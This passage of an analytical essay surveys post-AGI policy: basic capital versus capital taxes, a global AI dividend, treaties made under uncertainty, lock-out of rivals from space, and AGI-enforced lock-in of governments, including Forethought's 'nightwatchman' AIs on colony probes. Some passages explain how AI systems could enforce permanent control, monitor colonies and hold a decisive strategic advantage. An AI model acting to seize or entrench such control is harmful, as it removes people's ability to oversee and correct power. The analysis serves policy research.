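| AI can do all essential tasks | Capital's share of income approaches 100% | Basic capital works best, followed by cash funded from capital taxes |
| Human and AI economies grow side by side | People's share of the total shrinks | Redistribution among people can't restore that share |
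| AI takes everything | People have whatever AI allows them | Human policy becomes irrelevant |

Basic capital is better than a capital tax because it changes who owns the machines. Under a tax, the current owners keep them and have good reason to hide their wealth and lobby for smaller payments. The permits that fund the Citizen's Dividend in the AI Futures Project's Plan A have a similar weakness, but they would be harder to evade because companies pay for them before building.

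Growiec and colleagues expect computers and robots to become the scarce part of the AI industry, which would make taxes on AI services, such as a charge on each word a chatbot produces, less important over time. If Wossnig is right that companies with the best models will keep their pricing power, these taxes could keep raising money for much longer.

Growiec and colleagues rank consumption taxes below capital taxes, while Korinek and Lockwood do the opposite. They disagree mostly about what to measure. Growiec and colleagues look at how much each policy reduces inequality, and their framework doesn't calculate how much a capital tax would reduce growth. Korinek and Lockwood focus on that effect. A country that mainly wanted to prevent poverty could reasonably choose a consumption tax, but one that feared rule by a few owners would need to spread ownership of capital.

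### Payments across borders

Each policy described so far helps the citizens of one country. A country that owns little AI might lose export jobs and have no AI companies to tax. Yelizarova, a researcher at the Windfall Trust, proposes a global dividend that would go first to the poorest communities. She argues that everyone has a claim to it because AI companies built their models on public data and centuries of shared knowledge.

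If world output is $120 trillion a year and the fund receives 1% of it, an equal split among eight billion people would give each person $150 a year. If the money went only to the poorest 700 million, each would get about $1,700, which would greatly improve their lives. Starting with the poorest therefore makes sense even before AI produces much new wealth.

The Windfall Clause was an early plan to raise the money. Under it, AI companies would promise to share any profits above a very high level, such as 1% of world output. Yelizarova thinks the original version is too weak, because companies can hide profits or move them. If world output were $120 trillion, the 1% threshold would be $1.2 trillion. A company that made $1.5 trillion could shift $400 billion to a subsidiary outside the agreement and owe nothing.

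Companies would find it harder to evade a fund that owned their shares, but the fund would have to buy into the right companies early, and the profits may go to chipmakers or to firms that quietly automate their own staff's work. Governments could tax AI profits and send some of the money abroad, but voters might resist that, especially if they had just lost their jobs. Yelizarova expects a crisis to change what is politically possible, as the Second World War did before 44 countries designed the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund in 1944. But those countries needed each other's trade and soldiers, while a country with all the robots might need very little from the rest.

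### Deals made before anyone knows who will win

Such a country would have more reason to share if it had agreed to do so before it knew it would win. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example in which the United States and China each control 10 units of resources and each have a 50% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units and the loser 1. If each country values going from 1 unit to 100 as much as going from 100 to 10,000, the gamble is worth the same to it as a guaranteed 100 units. Agreeing beforehand to an equal split would give each country 5,000.

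The agreement gets harder to reach as the winner becomes clearer. A country with a 90% chance of winning would value the gamble at about 4,000 units, so it would still accept half. At 95%, it would value the gamble at about 6,300 and demand more than half. A country certain to win would have no selfish reason to sign.

The example assumes that both governments dislike risk. A government that considered 10,000 units twice as good as 5,000 would gain nothing from the deal. Some leaders might also prefer a chance of total victory to any arrangement that left their rival strong.

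Enforcement is the bigger problem, because a country that is about to win has the most to gain by breaking its promise. Forethought suggests the two countries could grow in step and respond to small violations before either gets far ahead. They could also build AI systems that retaliate automatically, or a joint military force under AI control that neither could command alone. But each side would have to check that the systems worked as promised, and the technology for a breakaway might be easy to hide. Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work, but is more hopeful than not.

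A shorter-term agreement might be easier to sign. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed a review after 30 years, partly because nobody knew what the continent's resources would be worth. But whoever is stronger at the review can demand better terms, so both sides might race to be ahead by then.

Companies could make simpler deals under existing law. While their leading models are roughly equal in capability, two AI companies could each give the other 30% of their shares, so that the loser's owners would have a stake in the winner. Courts could enforce the swap as long as they had power over both companies. The swap would give the companies less reason to compete and wouldn't help people who owned shares in neither.

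Individuals might also trade claims on future income, for example by selling part of a later dividend for cash now. Forethought worries that people would make bad deals before they understood what they were giving up, as Russians did with their vouchers, and might never be able to earn the money back. Courts could cancel deals that were clearly unwise when people made them, and governments could limit how much anyone may sign away, perhaps to 10% of what they will eventually receive.

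## Who would control resources beyond Earth, and could that control become permanent?

An early claim to resources in space could be worth more than all the property on Earth. The sun gives off about 64 billion times as much power as solar panels covering all of Earth's land might supply, so whoever captured a millionth of it would have about 64,000 times as much power as those panels. People might therefore keep everything they own on Earth and still end up with a tiny share of total wealth.

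Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a country or company with enough energy could outgrow and dominate all the others without fighting them. Almost all the resources that anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system, so how people divide them could matter for as long as civilisation lasts.

### Earth, the solar system and other stars

Competition for long-run control could go through three stages. On Earth, one actor might win with AI or self-copying machines that nobody else can match. If nobody does, the competition moves to the rest of the solar system, where the main resource is sunlight. Machines could collect it with a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar panels orbiting the sun. Robots would mine asteroids for material, and power from the early panels would run the factories that make more panels. If nobody wins there either, the competition spreads to other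 stars.

A head start could matter more around the sun than on Earth. Suppose two countries can each double their solar panels every six months, and one starts two years before the other. The leader then has 16 times as many panels for as long as both keep growing. On Earth, the rival might catch up after the leader ran out of land and energy. Around the sun, both could keep building until they had captured nearly all the sunlight, with only about 6% of it going to the rival. The rival might lose even that if the leader's panels orbited closer to the sun and shaded its own.

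Other stars could become reachable soon afterwards. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), estimates that a few minutes or hours of the sun's energy output could send small spacecraft, at close to the speed of light, to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Each craft could carry an AGI and tiny robots, which would build an industrial base and a radio telescope to receive further instructions.

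If defending a star system is much easier than conquering it, the first owners could keep it indefinitely. A rule of "finders keepers" would then favour whoever had the most power when launches to other stars began, and an auction would favour whoever was richest. *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* objects that in the epilogue of *AI 2040*, people's wealth from before AGI becomes a permanent right to cosmic resources.

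Existing law offers little guidance on how to divide resources beyond Earth. Countries that signed the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 agreed to use space "for the benefit and in the interest of all countries", but that principle doesn't specify how many asteroids a mining company may take. Phenomenal World (2026) adds that corporate interests increasingly influence the rules on satellites, debris and orbits.

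### Could a first mover shut everyone else out?

For now, everything people use in space has to leave Earth on a rocket. In a Forethought podcast (November 2026), Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying.

A lead in launch capacity would be less secure than it seems if machines in space could build more machines. A country that launches 99 times as much as everyone else combined is between six and seven doublings ahead. If industry in space doubles every six months, that is a lead of a little over three years. Other countries could still use their 1% of launch capacity to start their own industry in space, so launching more than they do would not be enough to keep them out.

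Jordan Stone, Parrack and Fin Moorhouse examine how a leader might shut out its rivals in *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, which Forethought published in October. In a "soft lock-out", the leader takes scarce assets, for example by filling useful orbits with data centres and claiming the best sites on the Moon. They estimate that this would add $49–73 billion to a rival's costs, or 5–7% of the roughly $1 trillion needed for a comparable presence in space. A country that thought its future was at stake would presumably pay the extra.

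In a "hard lock-out", the leader destroys rivals' rockets soon after launch with interceptors that orbit the Earth. FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) traces this idea to a US Air Force programme of 1961. A later version, Brilliant Pebbles, grew out of President Reagan's missile defence programme and closely resembles Golden Dome, the system America is now planning. Stone and colleagues estimate that attempting a hard lock-out would cost $150–390 billion to set up, or $0.6–1.6 trillion over 20 years. They cite an estimate of about $1.2 trillion over 20 years for Golden Dome, so America may spend that much on a similar system anyway.

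Rivals could respond by launching many rockets at once. At any moment, most interceptors are over some other part of the Earth. If only one in a hundred is within reach of a launch site, stopping ten rockets launched together takes at least 1,000 interceptors, and stopping each extra rocket takes another hundred. Stone and colleagues based their estimate on today's fixed launch sites, so launches from ships might well raise the cost.

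Rivals could also jam or hack the interceptors, attack them with lasers or anti-satellite weapons, strike the leader's launch sites, or threaten war on Earth. China has already invested in anti-satellite weapons and in an orbital bombardment system that could get past space-based defences, according to FPRI (2025).

Stone and colleagues see about a 5% chance that lock-out leads to a decisive strategic advantage. They give 85% to a large lead, gained mostly through growth in space, that a well-resourced rival could still overcome, and 10% to power in space reflecting power on Earth. Their 5% seems reasonable, because the leader would have to keep shooting down rockets for years without provoking a nuclear war. Parrack expects America to build the capability but not use it. Even unused interceptors could influence a deal over AI, since China might make concessions in return for guaranteed access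 to space.

### What turns a lead into lock-in

A lead in space becomes permanent only if it survives what has ended past regimes, including revolts, foreign enemies and successors with different goals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and lock-in* that AGI could make institutions far more durable, allowing them to preserve a detailed set of goals and pursue them competently for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

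MacAskill summarises how a world government could make its control permanent. It would write a constitution and train an AGI to enforce it. The AGI might govern directly, or the government might build all its military and police robots to obey the constitution and stop anyone from building disloyal ones. Keeping copies of the AGI in many places would protect it from local disasters. As newer AI systems learned and changed, the government could reload the original to check whether they still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to explain the US Constitution.

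Copies also allow error correction. If each copy of a stored goal has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted each year, a single copy has an even chance of lasting 69 years. With eleven copies, the government can compare them each year and restore any that differ from the majority. This fails only if at least six are corrupted in the same year, which would happen about once in two billion years if the errors were independent.

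Rulers would also need faithful successors and obedient subjects. Most future minds will probably be AI systems, and their makers could choose the systems' goals. MacAskill therefore expects the subjects of a post-AGI dictatorship to support it sincerely, which would make mass surveillance unnecessary. A ruler might not need a successor at all. In MacAskill's example, Stalin uploads his mind to a computer and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

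A government could start with much less control than this and build it up over time. If it can secure its power for 10 years, it might use them to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". For lock-in, the risk of losing power must keep shrinking from one period to the next. Suppose the risk is 10% in the first period and halves in each later one, even though the periods keep getting longer. The government then has about an 81% chance of never losing power. If the risk stayed at 10% per period, the government would have only a 35% chance of surviving the first ten periods, about 10,000 years, and would almost certainly fall eventually.

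Permanent control doesn't require a single world power, because two countries could make a treaty permanent in the same way if each could inspect the other's AI systems. MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-term future could be, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

### What could break it

Error correction prevents only one kind of drift. A constitution has to cover situations its writers never imagined, and the original AGI would know nothing about them. Someone would have to explain each one to it, and could slant the explanation. An immortal ruler might also change their mind. MacAskill accepts that a dictator could later give up power, but thinks the long-term outcome would still depend heavily on who the dictator was.

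Outside shocks have ended many regimes. MacAskill expects fewer such shocks once AI can forecast disasters and people have discovered nearly every possible technology, but a regime would first have to survive a period in which inventions arrived faster than ever. He also thinks that if intelligent life on Earth disappeared for good, aliens would have about an even chance of eventually settling this part of the universe. If that is right, a regime that lasted long enough might have to deal with aliens, which could be another outside shock.

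If several powers share control, none can impose its values on all the others, and competition may force each to keep changing. But the division itself could become permanent if defence is always much easier than attack, because each power could then keep its territory and lock in whatever constitution it likes there.

Distance is a bigger problem for a central government. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that past empires held together with message delays of up to about three months, the time a nineteenth-century ship took to sail from England to Australia. Light reaches Neptune in about four hours, so a government could communicate easily with the whole solar system. But a message would take more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun, and about 2.5 million years to reach the Andromeda galaxy. A government on Earth couldn't manage colonies that far away, but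 it could decide what the colonists took with them.

### A nightwatchman on every probe

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent AI that enforces a few universal rules. The name comes from Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which protects people and their property, enforces contracts and does little else. The idea also appears briefly in the space supplement to *AI 2040*.

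The rules would prevent harms that one colony could inflict even if no colony could conquer another. If colonists may keep whatever they reach first, they have a reason to burn huge amounts of energy on launching more and faster probes. Such a race would favour value systems aimed only at expansion. Forethought is unsure how much energy it would waste.

A reckless colony might also destroy all the others. One theoretical danger is false vacuum decay, in which a bubble expanding at the speed of light destroys every particle it reaches. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that a very advanced civilisation could deliberately trigger it. A cruel or misguided colony could also cause far more suffering than factory farming does today, and its neighbours might be unable to stop it.

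Punishing these acts afterwards would often be useless, because news from another galaxy could take millions of years to arrive and vacuum decay would leave nobody to impose a punishment. A very large number of colonies would also make rare events likely. If each of 100 billion colonies had a one-in-a-billion chance of becoming extremely cruel, about 100 would.

A nightwatchman would keep a decisive strategic advantage over its colony. It would monitor heavy industry and computing, and make sure that any new superintelligence either shared its goals or couldn't interfere. It would also stop probes from leaving without their own nightwatchman, though very slow probes, or those that couldn't copy themselves, might not need one. Otherwise, the colonists could live as they liked. The system would have to start before the first dangerous probe left, because a nightwatchman sent later might never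 catch up, or might find the colony too strong to control.

Colonies could also ask their nightwatchmen to enforce agreements. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth agrees to devote resources to creating pure happiness, which Andy in Andromeda values, and Andy agrees to run digital copies of Earl. Without a nightwatchman to check, Earl might keep his side of the bargain for two million years before learning that Andy had cheated. Nightwatchmen might also collect taxes for projects such as defence against aliens. Legitimate authorities could update the rules, perhaps after a vote, until the expansion of the universe carried distant colonies out of contact.

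Forethought concedes that sending out nightwatchmen would itself lock in their rules. A code that was too broad and hard to change could prevent moral progress everywhere, but rogue colonies could evade one that was too narrow or easy to change. Even rules that seem simple are hard to write. The AI Futures Project acknowledges in its space supplement that a superintelligence might need to do a lot of thinking just to define torture and slavery precisely.

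Forethought also worries that a flaw in a shared design could affect every colony. Using different designs would limit the damage from any one flaw but make it more likely that at least one design was flawed. The table compares one design with 100 independent designs, each used by an equal number of colonies, assuming each design has a 1% chance of a serious flaw.

| | One shared design | 100 independent designs |
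|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one flawed design | 1% | 63% |
| Share of colonies that each flaw affects | 100% | 1% |

Using a hundred designs is safer if the main worry is that nightwatchmen will turn on their own colonies, but using one is safer if the worry is vacuum decay, because a single failure could kill everyone. Forethought wants the expected number of failures, across all colonies and the whole future, to be far below one. To keep it at 0.01 with 100 billion colonies, each nightwatchman's chance of ever failing could be no higher than one in ten trillion. Forethought admits that this isn't possible today but hopes that backups, error correction and mathematically verified software could eventually make nightwatchmen that reliable.

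Surveillance would be extensive, perhaps covering every large industrial site in every star system, and some people would find that incompatible with freedom or privacy. Forethought suggests lighter checks for minor offences such as tax evasion. The nightwatchmen could also switch themselves off once galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect each other. By then a disaster in one galaxy could not spread to others, but nobody would be left to prevent extreme cruelty.

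Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that the AI would enforce only a narrow code. This condition is sensible but very demanding, because an AI strong enough to stop a colony from doing anything forbidden could also rule it. Much would also depend on who wrote the code, since a country with nearly all the world's launch capacity could write rules that protected its own claims.

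### Leaving space ungoverned, or waiting

Some people would prefer no universal rules. The investor Peter Thiel has described space as "a limitless possibility for escape from world politics". Without shared rules, nobody could impose bad ones everywhere, and colonies could try many ways of living. This could work fairly well if defence is easy and no colony can destroy the rest. But whoever launched first would still get the most resources, and people in a cruel colony would have nobody to protect them.

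Humanity could instead delay expansion until people had thought carefully about what they wanted. Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* quotes the Global Priorities Institute's description of a "long reflection", a period of perhaps tens of thousands of years in which people would work out what is ultimately of value. They might do this before an irreversible step such as spreading to the stars.

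*Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) explains Bostrom's argument that every second of delay in settling space forgoes vast numbers of worthwhile lives that people could create there. The argument works only for someone who wants to maximise total welfare and doesn't heavily discount future lives. Even then, the loss may be proportionally small. If civilisation could last ten billion years, waiting 10,000 years would use up a millionth of that time, so the delay would be worthwhile if it made the rest more than a millionth better.

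The risks of waiting are a stronger objection. While everyone lives on one planet, a single disaster could kill them all, and 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* lists protection from such disasters as a benefit of settling space. Somebody would also have to enforce the delay. A government that could ground every rocket for 10,000 years could use that time to make its own power permanent, and people might then lose the choice they had waited to make.

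AI might make the delay much shorter. *For A Deep Reflection* accepts that freezing progress for 1,000 years isn't realistic, but argues that automated thinking could achieve something similar much sooner. Stefan Torges disputes this in *How long is the long reflection?* (Forethought, November 2026), arguing that AI can greatly speed up learning facts, but that changing one's values takes experience and practice on the timescale of a human life.

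In one of Torges's examples, an AI simulates a person's future and reports that after enough reflection they would want to fill the world with a particular crystalline structure, which they don't want now. Other ways of simulating their reflection might give different answers, and the person would have to choose which to trust. Torges concludes that reflection could take only months if people handed nearly all of it to AI, but they would then be giving control of the future to versions of themselves whose values might seem alien to them.

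Torges accepts that AI could help people find moral facts faster, if such facts exist, though people would still have to care about them. The argument also matters less for decisions that must come before expansion. People who disagree about what is ultimately valuable could still agree that nobody may destroy the universe and that most of it should stay unclaimed for a few decades. Like other deals between rivals, this agreement would be easier to reach before one country had nearly all the launch capacity.
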